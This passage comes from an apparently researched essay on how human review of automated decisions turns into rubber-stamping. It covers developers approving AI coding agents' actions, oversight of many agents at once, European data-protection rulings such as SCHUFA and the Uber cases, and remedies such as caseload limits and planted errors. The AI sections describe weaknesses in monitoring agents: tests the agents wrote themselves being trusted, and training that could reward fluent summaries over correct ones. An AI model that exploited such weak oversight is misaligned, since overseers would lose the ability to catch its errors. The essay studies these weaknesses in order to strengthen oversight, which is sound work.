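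Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code just as closely. I find that argument weak, because better code would also get more approvals and need fewer comments, and they acknowledge that they did not directly measure the code's quality. Whatever the cause, people who approve in 37% of their reviews still exercise far more choice than people who approve 97% of prompts.

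### What developers say they check

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned with it and reviewed its work afterwards, but they rarely watched it while it ran. Most gave their agents small tasks, which made it easier to wait for the result.

They used four shortcuts to review finished work:

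- They read the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. The check was then only as good as the tests, which an agent had sometimes written too.
- They skimmed the agent's summaries, explanations and output for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent when they were working with something unfamiliar, where they were least able to spot a mistake.

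One developer, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, had shipped a feature written in it. The developer had reviewed every line, and "they looked legit". Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when the agents agreed.

The same people did not always take shortcuts. One participant read and approved every line of code for larger products because colleagues relied on the participant's knowledge of the code in meetings. Another let the agent run freely on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration. Dhanorkar and colleagues therefore see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not as laziness. They interviewed only seventeen people, mostly from one well-resourced company, so the study can't establish how common the shortcuts are. The tasks were also small, which limits how well the findings apply to today's agents, which Anthropic describes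 leaving to run for hours.

Of the 107 practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues asked about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is hard to reconcile with testers approving 86% of clearly dangerous commands. The testers may not have taken the task seriously, or developers may remember themselves as more careful than they are, as the foreclosure signers did.

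In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not much more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer can read every line of the finished code and still miss that the agent opened a file of passwords, because opening a file leaves no trace in the code.

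Developers who knew about the risks did not report checking more closely either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving more without close review for six of the seven types of action in the survey. This conflicts with the idea from the interviews that people check more when mistakes would be serious. Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour, so they can't resolve the conflict.

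### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising an agent does more than tire people. In their view, "oversight degrades the overseer", so the longer people supervise an agent, the less able they become to do it. This extends Bainbridge's point about unused skills to judgement. People who no longer do the work have fewer occasions to look for evidence and weigh alternatives, so they find it harder to recognise a mistake and approve more readily.

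Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't show that it has happened. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that an AI system is doing well. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers train systems on those approvals, training could reward confident summaries and easily skimmed plans. That would make later reviewers even less careful.

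The evidence for long-term decline in skills is thinner than the evidence for careless approval. It includes developers' own accounts and interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, but Samir Passi co-wrote both papers, so they aren't fully independent. Another study found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but that task is rather different from approving commands. Anthropic's test covers single sessions, so it can't show whether skills fade over months.

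Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions while following a plan with many steps, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These differences make adapting harder but don't rule it out. Wu and colleagues cite records of millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users switched on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Those users may have been shifting their attention to where it was more useful.

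Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that better tools will solve the problem, but reply that explanations can be wrong and that using them takes the attention people are losing. No screen design can make up for a shift that is too long. Still, Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line displays of changes were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action. Having something concrete to look at may help, or the developers who inspected the displays may have been more careful already.

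The last objection is that AI systems will become trustworthy enough to need no human overseer. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated the necessary advances, and that training on people's preferences can't produce them if people prefer fluent, agreeable answers to correct ones. This seems right, but it doesn't address Anthropic's more modest claim, made the same month, that an imperfect classifier can already do better than a typical person clicking through prompts.

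### When a group of agents needs one signature

So far each person has supervised one agent, or perhaps a few. In their framework for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for what may happen when one person supervises many. Agents can act faster than their overseers can follow, and more agents produce more activity. People may then trust the output too much, tire of repeated requests and eventually stop engaging. This can go unnoticed for a long time before a serious failure gets through.

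They base their argument on earlier research on automation and report no measurements of people overseeing groups of agents. They also found, in consultations with industry, that organisations rarely connect agents together by design, although coding tools do start several helpers at once.

If each agent produces a decision every five minutes and a proper check takes four minutes, one reviewer can keep up with one agent. With two agents, an hour's decisions need 96 minutes of checking, and with 20, the reviewer has 15 seconds for each decision. Checks may also take longer as the number of agents grows. Reid and colleagues note that the reasoning behind a decision can be spread over several agents and handoffs, so that no single log contains all of it. Both the number of cases and the reading time per case in Naito's inequality would then increase.

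Suppose a group of agents makes a decision, such as which claims to deny, and a person must approve it before it takes effect. The person would see one proposal instead of hundreds of steps. That might help, since users push back on plans far more often than on commands. But the agents would probably also write the summary, and checking it would require reconstructing how they reached the decision.

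Agreement among the agents could also mislead the ratifier. Reid and colleagues warn that when many agents run from the same specification, one flaw can repeat identically in all of them. If ten such agents endorse a denial, it may look as though ten reviewers have checked it, when their agreement may be worth little more than a single opinion. The developer who felt safer when two agents agreed was using different agents, which may be less likely to share a flaw.

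Refusing may also become harder. Other agents could be waiting for the approval, or could already have built on the decision, so a refusal would delay or discard a lot of work. In the model, this raises *k*, the effort of overruling the machine.

An institution could test its human review before relying on it. Reid and colleagues suggest replaying old decisions to reviewers at their normal workload and comparing the errors they catch with those found in an evaluation with enough time. If reviewers catch far fewer errors at the normal pace, the agents are producing decisions faster than people can really ratify them.

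## What courts and regulators have found: token review under European data protection law

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions that software makes alone, so whether a decision was lawful can depend on whether a person really took part in it. An employer, bank or platform can avoid the restriction by having a person make the decision. Courts and regulators have therefore had to consider what happens when that person only clicks to approve the software's decision.

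### When a click doesn't count

Under Article 22, people have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let people ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. It must also tell them that software is deciding and give them meaningful information about the logic it uses.

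An organisation can avoid the duties that apply to solely automated decisions by having a person review each one, if that review counts as human involvement. This gives it a reason to spend as little as possible on review. Someone who spends five seconds on each case can sign off 5,760 cases in an eight-hour day. If such brief review were enough, one employee could take a whole department's decisions outside Article 22.

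According to the regulators, it isn't enough. The EU's data protection authorities adopted guidance on Article 22 in 2017 and revised it the next year, under the reference WP251. Their example is an employee who routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result. Those decisions are still solely automated. For human involvement to count, it has to be more than a token gesture, and the guidance has three tests for the reviewer:

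- They have the authority to change the decision.
- They have the competence to change it.
- They consider all the relevant data.

If European law had applied to Cigna's medical directors, they would probably have passed the first two tests, because they were doctors with the power to approve a claim. They would have failed the third, because they signed without opening the patients' files. The Polish job counsellors are harder to judge, because they met the unemployed person and could change the profile, but changed only 0.58% of profiles. A regulator might take that as a sign that they had no actual influence, although the figure has other possible explanations.

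The guidance has no separate test for time, so a qualified reviewer with full authority and access to every document may still have only 20 seconds. A regulator could reply that nobody can consider all the relevant data in 20 seconds, which is more convincing for a thick medical file than for a one-page form. The guidance also asks organisations to record, in the risk assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing, how far people are involved and at what stage. An office can write only "reviewed by a caseworker" there, but also recording the minutes per case and the number of changed outcomes would give a court evidence to test.

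The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), proposed a somewhat stricter standard in a 2025 consultation. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the AP's draft says reviewers should have real authority to overrule the software and should use that authority when a case calls for it. An organisation can meet the first requirement with a job description, but the second concerns what reviewers do with wrong proposals, which is much closer to the detection rate.

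### The credit score that was already a decision

The most important judgment on Article 22 is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. It addresses which of two companies had made a decision and hardly mentions reviewers.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, predicts whether people will repay a loan by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics, and sends the resulting score to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. The company told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights, citing business confidentiality. It added that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the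 decisions.

This left OQ with nobody to ask. SCHUFA knew how the score worked but said it had decided nothing, while the lender had made the decision but generally wouldn't know how the score worked. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020. She took the commissioner to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision. The judges went through the three conditions of Article 22:

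1. There has to be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. The decision has to rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the question from Wiesbaden already described it as automated.
3. The decision has to have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree. Here the judges relied on a factual finding by the Wiesbaden court, that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

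The EU Court of Justice concluded that a credit score is itself the decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the three exceptions in Article 22(2) of the GDPR applies. The Wiesbaden court, which had referred the case, seriously doubted that German law provided one, because that law regulated the use of scores but not their production.

The judges' main reason was that a narrower reading would make Article 22 easy to circumvent. If the score counted only as a preparatory step, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the lender couldn't give one. The judges also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. This protects the many people who wouldn't know to do so. In an AP survey reported by PPC Land, almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could ask for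 a person to step in.

Under the judgment, once the score counts as the decision, the agency can't defend it by pointing to a token review, such as a loan officer clicking "refuse" afterwards. The judges reached this result without examining how any reviewer worked or setting a minimum review time. They also did not say what share of refusals amounts to "almost all", or whether the lender's own refusal was a solely automated decision.

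The finding that almost everyone with a poor score was refused a loan doesn't show whether loan officers read the files, because an officer who reads every file could refuse as many applicants as one who opens none.

A careful lender could argue that its officers assess income and debts for themselves, and that agreeing with a score is different from drawing strongly on it. This interpretation seems reasonable, but the judgment neither adopts nor rejects it. If only outcomes matter, refusal records are enough evidence for a court, but under the lender's interpretation the court needs evidence of what the officers read.

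Later cases have applied the idea without making it much more precise. PPC Land lists three:

- Austria's data protection authority ruled in September 2025 that automated credit scoring indicators were unlawful under Article 22.
- A German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain how it had calculated individual scores.
- In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

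The Berlin case suggests that the consequence doesn't have to be as serious as the loss of a loan. In PPC Land's account, none of the three cases depended on how closely a person had looked at a score before acting on it.

The SCHUFA reasoning applies less clearly when one organisation both runs the software and employs the reviewer. An explanation can't then be lost between two companies, and the guidance on token involvement already covers the case, so a court would have to examine the reviewer's role.

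Article 22 can also apply when software only sorts cases. A tax office, for example, may use software to choose which returns an official checks and to assess the rest automatically. The automatic assessments have legal effects, so they need a legal basis under Article 22. Selecting a return for a check brings a person into the case, but it could still significantly affect the taxpayer if the office stores the resulting suspicion or shares it for other purposes before anyone has examined it. An office that counts only the cases its officials review would miss both problems.

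### Two courts and Uber's fraud team

The courts examined an actual review team in Uber's dispute with its drivers. Summaries of the outcome differ, largely because Amsterdam judges ruled three times on drivers Uber had removed from its app, and the first ruling came in a separate case that Uber did not contest.

In February 2021, the Amsterdam District Court issued a default judgment in favour of six drivers, declaring that Uber had dismissed them by solely automated means. ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021) reported that the judgment called for their reinstatement and for €150,000 in fines and compensation. Uber said it had learned of the case only a week before commenting, and blamed the drivers' lawyers for not following proper procedure. Zwenne (2022) presents the judgment in slides, under a heading stating that Uber did use automated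 decision-making. But the court had not heard Uber's side, so the ruling is very weak evidence of how Uber reviewed its drivers.

The contested rulings came the following month, when the same court decided two cases about Uber and one about Ola, a similar company (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). One of the Uber cases concerned four drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for alleged fraud. According to Uber's account of its procedure, summarised in De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, software detects possible fraud and a specialised team then investigates the facts, using internal protocols and its own experience. Uber deactivates an account only if two members of the team agree. Based on this account, the judges found meaningful human intervention and rejected the drivers' claim.

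In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the finding on human review because the reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* recounts that the drivers received a notice saying they had committed fraud and lost their accounts without any personal contact. The decisions therefore counted as solely automated.

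The first court accepted a description of Uber's review procedure, while the appeal judges wanted Uber to show that the review had substance. The appeal judges' approach seems better, because a procedure that sounds thorough, as Uber's does, may not be followed in practice. Mortgage employees' affidavits also sounded thorough, but the employees had sworn to personal knowledge of figures they had never verified.

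Even requiring two people to agree doesn't guarantee much. If each independently catches half of the software's mistakes, a wrongly flagged driver has a 75% chance of keeping the account. If the second person follows the first, the chance is 50%, and if neither reads the file, it is zero. In the earlier illustration, a reviewer with one minute per file would catch 18% of errors. Two such independent reviewers would together let about a third of wrongly flagged drivers keep their accounts.

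Uber could have answered the question with ordinary business records, most usefully the number of alerts per employee, the time spent on each, and the share of flagged drivers whom the team cleared. If the team had cleared 300 out of 1,000, it would be hard to call its work symbolic. Companies have a reason to keep such figures if courts ask for them, but a reason not to if courts accept a description of the review, because detailed logs could only contradict it.

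The appeal judges found that Uber had not shown that its team did more than click through cases. This does not prove that the team only clicked through them, because a company may do real reviews and document them badly. Still, only the company can see what its reviewers do, so it makes sense to expect the evidence from the company. The GDPR also makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply with its principles. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, treats the ruling as a guide to what genuine human involvement should include. The US judge in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* was similarly unwilling to treat pushing a button as a doctor's decision.

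The drivers mainly won information. Once a decision counts as solely automated, the people affected can ask about its logic. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three appeal judgments about Uber and Ola, notes that the court largely granted the drivers' requests to know how the algorithms worked. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, published by ADCU, the drivers' union behind the case, the district court later found that Uber still hadn't explained the dismissal of two drivers from the UK and Portugal. The court imposed the €584,000 penalty and added €4,000 for each further day.

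### A fine of nearly €825 million for having no reviewer

In August 2026 the AP fined Uber €824,990,000 under Article 22 and the GDPR's rules on informing people. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. The AP handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. Toby Sterling of Reuters saw the decision of 17 August and described it in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The AP announced the fine four days later but had not yet published the full text, according to Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026), a commercial analysis.

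According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that worked with the AP on the case, software temporarily blocked drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking a detour to raise the fare. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, some temporarily and some permanently. Uber disputes the finding about permanent deactivations.

| Reason | Length | The AP's finding | Uber's position |
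|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | Temporary | Automated, with no human part | These suspensions were usually brief |
| Suspected fraud | Permanent | Not among the violations announced | A person always reviewed them |
| Low ratings | Temporary | Automated, with no human part | No separate denial reported |
| Low ratings | Permanent | Automated, with no human part | It never automated permanent deactivations |

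The second row is the kind of decision the Court of Appeal had examined in 2023. The other three concern, in the CNIL's words, a complete absence of human intervention. So the largest Article 22 penalty discussed here is for having no reviewer, and it gives little guidance on how good a reviewer must be. For temporary suspensions, the appeal may depend on whether a short loss of income affects a driver significantly enough. The AP says it does, because a blocked driver can't earn anything through Uber.

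Uber and the Dutch regulator disagree about whether permanent deactivations were automated. Kaamel reports that Uber says it never automated them, and that it calls the fine disproportionate partly because it has ended the policies in question. Both statements can be true if those policies concerned only temporary suspensions. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, an October 2026 summary by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, repeats the finding that persistent low ratings led to automatic permanent deactivation. It adds that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and that no court has made a final decision yet.

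Uber told Reuters that the fine was disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. At half an hour per driver, one reviewer could have handled all 126 cases in 63 hours, or about eight working days, so a shortage of review capacity can't explain leaving those decisions to software. It might explain automating the temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which were probably far more numerous, but the public accounts don't give their number.

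The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%. In the earlier model, a penalty's effect depends on the chance of having to pay it, which is uncertain. According to an analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were still challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far. But even a much smaller fine would equal the cost of many half-hour reviews.

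A penalty for having no reviewer may also push companies towards having a token one. A platform could hire somebody to confirm each flag in ten seconds. Under the guidance, those decisions would remain solely automated, but to establish that, a regulator would have to examine how the employee reviewed the flags, which takes more work than finding that there was no reviewer. The AP has shown that it will punish companies that have no reviewer, but it is unclear whether it will pursue those with a token one.

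Drivers have also gone to court over automated decisions that a person could hardly review. In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation claims that Uber breaks Article 22 by letting software set the driver's pay for each ride and choose who is offered it. Requiring a person to approve every ride would make the service unworkable, and the reviewers would have no time to check anything. If the foundation is right that none of the exceptions applies, Uber would therefore have to change how it sets pay and allocates rides.

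### New wording in Brussels and London

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new article would list the conditions under which organisations may make decisions by software alone, instead of being framed as an individual right. The proposal had not become law when the AP announced the Uber fine.

The most important change concerns contracts. Today a company that relies on the contract exception has to argue that automation is necessary, which is difficult if an employee could make the decision instead. Under the proposal, the fact that an employee could make the decision would not rule out automating it. Companies would then have less reason to employ people just to make automated decisions look human, and more could openly say that software decides, which would be more honest than a 1.2-second review.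 But the people affected would have to ask for a human review afterwards, and the evidence on appeals suggests that most of them wouldn't. PPC Land thinks the AP's analysis of Uber would have looked different under the new text.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Under the act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that definition must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. This resembles the question in SCHUFA of how strongly a lender draws on a score, but under the act it is only one factor. The act sets no minimum review time or override rate, though ministers can specify by regulation which cases do or don't count as having meaningful human involvement.

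Under this definition, the hiring managers in the UK regulator's study are probably meaningfully involved in decisions about the top applicants, whose answers they read, but not about the low scorers in the same recruitment round, whom they reject unread. The act also relaxes the rules for decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Outside sensitive categories such as health data, organisations may generally let software decide if they inform people and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. The definition therefore mostly determines who gets those safeguards.

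The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a person to decide whether to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. A platform would therefore need a person even for the brief suspensions at issue in the Uber case, and disputes are likely to shift to how much that person did. Kaamel notes that the people who oversee automated decisions must have the competence and authority to override them, and that a worker who asks for a review should in principle get a reasoned written reply within two weeks. The written reply may prove more useful than the requirement for a human decision, because it is hard to answer a driver's specific objections without reading the file.

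Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the act mentions by name. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

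The act originally set August 2026 as the date for these duties, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, courts and regulators will continue to rely mainly on Article 22.

Article 14 is more detailed than the guidance on Article 22, but it has much the same gap, because an overseer can understand the system perfectly and have a working override button yet still face 480 cases a day. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection. In Skitka's experiment, students who had been taught about these errors still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. A regulator might read the duty to provide "support" as including enough time for each case.

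The act requires a second person in one situation, when a system identifies someone remotely from a face or other physical feature. Two qualified people then generally have to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it.

### Should the law ask for a human at all?

In his 2021 article on flawed oversight rules, Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others ask for meaningful human input, much as the guidance does. According to Green, all three approaches depend on people doing something that the research suggests they can't do reliably.

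Green's more serious charge is that such policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can answer critics by promising that an official will make the final decision. The agency then puts the algorithm into use, and the official takes the blame when it fails. Without the promise, the agency might have had to show that the algorithm was good enough. Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the plan.

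The case law gives Green's argument some support. Uber's description of its fraud team was enough to win in the first court, although nobody appears to have measured how many mistakes the team caught. But people can oversee software to some extent. They caught about 60% of the excessive actions in Yan's experiment, and patent examiners with more hours found more grounds for rejection. How well people do depends heavily on the time, information and incentives they have. That is a good reason to demand evidence from each institution, as he proposes, rather than assume the answer.

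Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that reviewers may serve other purposes even if they catch few errors, and that a legislator should decide which of these purposes the law is meant to protect. Some of the nine roles they list have little to do with accuracy. A person can keep a service running when the software breaks down, or help someone deal with a system they don't understand. A human decision-maker may also protect the dignity of the person affected, who might reasonably object to a machine making decisions about their livelihood, even if those decisions are correct.

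This is a fair reply to anyone who would remove reviewers because of their low detection rate, but it is less helpful to an institution defending a rubber stamp. Suppose a driver's account really did show fraud, so no review could have changed the outcome. An employee who called the driver, listened to an explanation and gave reasons would still have shown the driver some respect. Confirming the flag without reading it would have done nothing for the driver's dignity, and the driver might never learn that an employee was involved.

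## Attempts to restore real review, and how well they worked

Green proposes requiring institutions to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. Many institutions discovered only years later that theirs didn't work, and then tried to fix it. Some cut reviewers' caseloads or began checking their work. Legislators wrote rules about who must make decisions, and software companies began asking people for approval less often. Only a few of these changes have been measured well enough to show how well they worked.

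### Social Security judges with fewer cases

The US Social Security Administration employs judges to hear appeals from people whose disability claims it has denied, usually twice. In 2007 it asked each judge to close 500 to 700 cases a year. Some closed far more, including one who closed 3,620 in fiscal 2010, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges from Our February 2012 Report* (2017). That is 33 minutes per case, assuming 250 eight-hour days a year. According to the Observer-Reporter's *Social Security judges rubberstamp claims*, another judge approved 99% of claims between 2005 and 2013 and told Congress that the claimants' pain was obvious.

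Approving a claim at this stage overturns an earlier refusal, but the agency estimated that drafting an approval takes about four hours and drafting a refusal eight. When judges sued over the case targets, the president of their association told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that if the goals are too high, "the easy way out is to pay the case". If the judges' account is right, haste led them to overturn refusals because that took less work, whereas hurried patent examiners and immigration board members accepted what was in front of them.

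A high approval rate doesn't show how many approvals were wrong. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with Both High Dispositions and High Allowance Rates* (2014) examined a sample of 275 approvals by 44 judges, each of whom had closed at least 700 cases and approved at least 85% of claims in two or more years since 2007. It estimated that 38 of the 275 claims, or 14%, would have been denied or dismissed if the agency's quality unit had checked them before payment. Across all the approvals by these judges, that comes to about 24,900 claims and $2 billion. Most of their approvals would probably have stood.

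From fiscal 2012 the agency limited how many new cases a judge could receive. The last column assumes 2,000 working hours a year.

| Fiscal year | Most new cases per judge | Hours available per case at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,200 | 1.7 |
| 2013 | 960 | 2.1 |
| 2014 | 840 | 2.4 |
| 2015 | 760 | 2.6 |

The number of judges with both very high volume and very high approval rates fell from 32 in fiscal 2009 to 7 in fiscal 2013. The share of sampled approvals with quality problems fell from 66% in 2010 to 28% in 2013.

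It is hard to attribute much of this decline to the limits, because the number of such judges had been falling since 2009, before the first limit took effect. Judges also had to close at least 700 cases to be counted, so lower volumes would shrink the group even if nobody read more carefully. Over the same period, the agency was training judges and checking their decisions, and 18 of the 44 had left by October 2014.

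The average approval rate fell too, from 67% in 2010 to 55% in 2016. But the average judge closed about 489 cases in 2010, well below even the strictest limit. The limits can't have directly affected a typical judge, so something else probably explains most of the drop.

By fiscal 2023 the agency had neither a maximum nor a minimum number of cases per judge, and judges closed an average of 301 each. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) reports that the number of judges with approval rates above 70% had fallen by two-thirds since 2010. But the gap between individual judges barely narrowed. Approval rates ranged from 6% to 95%, and a judge who approved 91% worked in the same office as one who approved 21%. The agency normally assigns cases in rotation, so differences between claimants are unlikely to explain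 a gap that large.

More time evidently didn't make judges agree, but it may still have made them more careful, because two judges can read the same file thoroughly and weigh it differently. The agency's appeals body reviewed decisions by the 24 judges with the most extreme rates and, for most of those judges, upheld more than 70% of the decisions it reviewed. It checks whether the evidence supports a decision and whether the judge made a legal error, so it can uphold decisions by both strict and generous judges.

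Lighter caseloads are expensive because they require more judges. At the 2023 pace, the agency would have needed about 2,270 judges to close the cases that 1,398 judges closed in 2010. The limits may explain only part of this difference, since fewer cases were waiting in 2023. But if an agency limits caseloads without hiring, claimants wait longer, and some of them have no other income.

### More hours for patent examiners

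Since the period that Frakes and Wasserman studied, the US patent office has started giving examiners extra time for longer or more complicated applications. Comparing the same examiners before and after this change would be a good test of Frakes and Wasserman's prediction that more time means fewer grants, because the extra time wouldn't have come with a promotion.

Doubling examination time would cost about $660 million. A reviewer on Jotwell considers that figure plausible given examiners' salaries and overheads, but doubts that the office could hire enough examiners of similar quality.

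A more basic objection comes from a critic quoted in IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), who says that more than 90% of patents are never litigated, licensed or turned into a product. If so, over nine-tenths of the extra money would go on patents that nobody uses. The patent office would do much better to spend it on the rest, but it can't reliably identify them when the applications arrive. The objection is weaker for benefits and insurance claims, where almost every wrong refusal affects somebody.

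Frakes and Wasserman also suggest a cheaper change. The office could cut examiners' hours by less than the usual 10–15% on promotion, or phase in the cut over a year instead of within two weeks. If examiners gradually learn to work faster after a promotion, a phased cut would give them time to do so before it takes full effect. It would not help examiners who have had years to adjust and still have too few hours.

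### Checking a random sample of approvals

In fiscal 2011 the Social Security Administration began checking a random sample of judges' approvals before paying the claimants. That year it reviewed 3,692 approvals and sent 17% back for a new decision. For the 44 high-volume judges, the figure was 32%.

The most common faults in the returned cases were that the judge had not dealt properly with medical opinions or with what the claimant could still do at work, so a return didn't mean the claimant was healthy. When judges looked at the returned cases again, they refused or dismissed about 23% of them. The outcome therefore eventually changed for about 4% of all sampled approvals, and for about 9% of those by the high-volume judges.

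These checks also corrected an imbalance in judges' incentives. Only claimants who lose have a reason to ask the appeals body for a review, so a judge in a hurry could expect more trouble from a wrong refusal than from a wrong approval. In the model of the self-interested reviewer, the chance of exposure (*q*) was close to zero for approvals. Random checks raised it, which may have contributed to the fall in approval rates.

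An office that already gets appeals against refusals would do well to start by sampling approvals. At Cigna, a sample of denials would probably reveal more than a sample of approvals, because few patients appealed denials and the company had a financial reason to track the claims it paid.

The agency also conducted "focused reviews" of individual judges whose figures looked odd. One judge had two of these reviews and a training course, and that judge's approval rate fell from 96% in 2010 to 76% in 2016. Another judge had training after each of two reviews, failed a third and went on leave while the agency sought to dismiss them. These cases suggest that feedback helps some reviewers, but they can't show how much. Approval rates were falling generally, and the agency had picked judges with extreme figures, which tend to become less extreme even without intervention.

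### Planted weapons at the airport

Airports have planted errors on a large scale for years. Their X-ray machines insert images of guns, knives and bombs into the scans of real bags, typically 1–4% of scans. Screeners press a button when they see a threat, and the machine immediately shows whether it was planted. In the EU, screeners who miss too many planted images must take extra training. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years.

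The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags, and screeners caught 79% of these items. Screeners who scored better on the planted images caught more of the real items. By a rough calculation from the published odds, a screener whose planted-image score was one standard deviation above average would catch about 85%.

This is good evidence that planted errors measure something real, but they overstate the detection rate. Screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the smuggled items. In an earlier survey that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of such images unrealistic. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes interviews in which screeners mentioned weapons placed where no terrorist would put them. Average scores at the European airport also rose over the four years. Screeners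 may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of them a year.

Rating an individual screener reliably takes many planted test items. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. That is enough for a first impression, but for decisions that affect someone's job, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9, which took an average of 481 items.

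An airport screener sees enough bags to reach such numbers, but a caseworker may not. If a caseworker decides 48 cases a day and the employer plants errors in 2.9% of them, as this airport did, it takes about 72 working days to reach 100 planted errors and well over a year to reach 481. A benefit office could still measure a whole team within weeks. These cases would take up only about 3% of the team's review time, but someone would have to write convincing false cases.

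The airport study doesn't test whether planting images makes screeners catch more real weapons, because every screener saw planted images. Laboratory results on that question conflict. Planting helped the students in Becker and colleagues' experiments. In the simulated cancer screening of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, it also raised the number of targets found, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. A screening service using such a method would recall many healthy women.

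Eye tracking by Becker and colleagues suggests that planted targets help by drawing people's eyes towards things that look like the targets planted most often. This helps to explain why plants have to resemble the real errors. People did not inspect more items or become more willing to call something a target.

### Appeals that reach the reviewer

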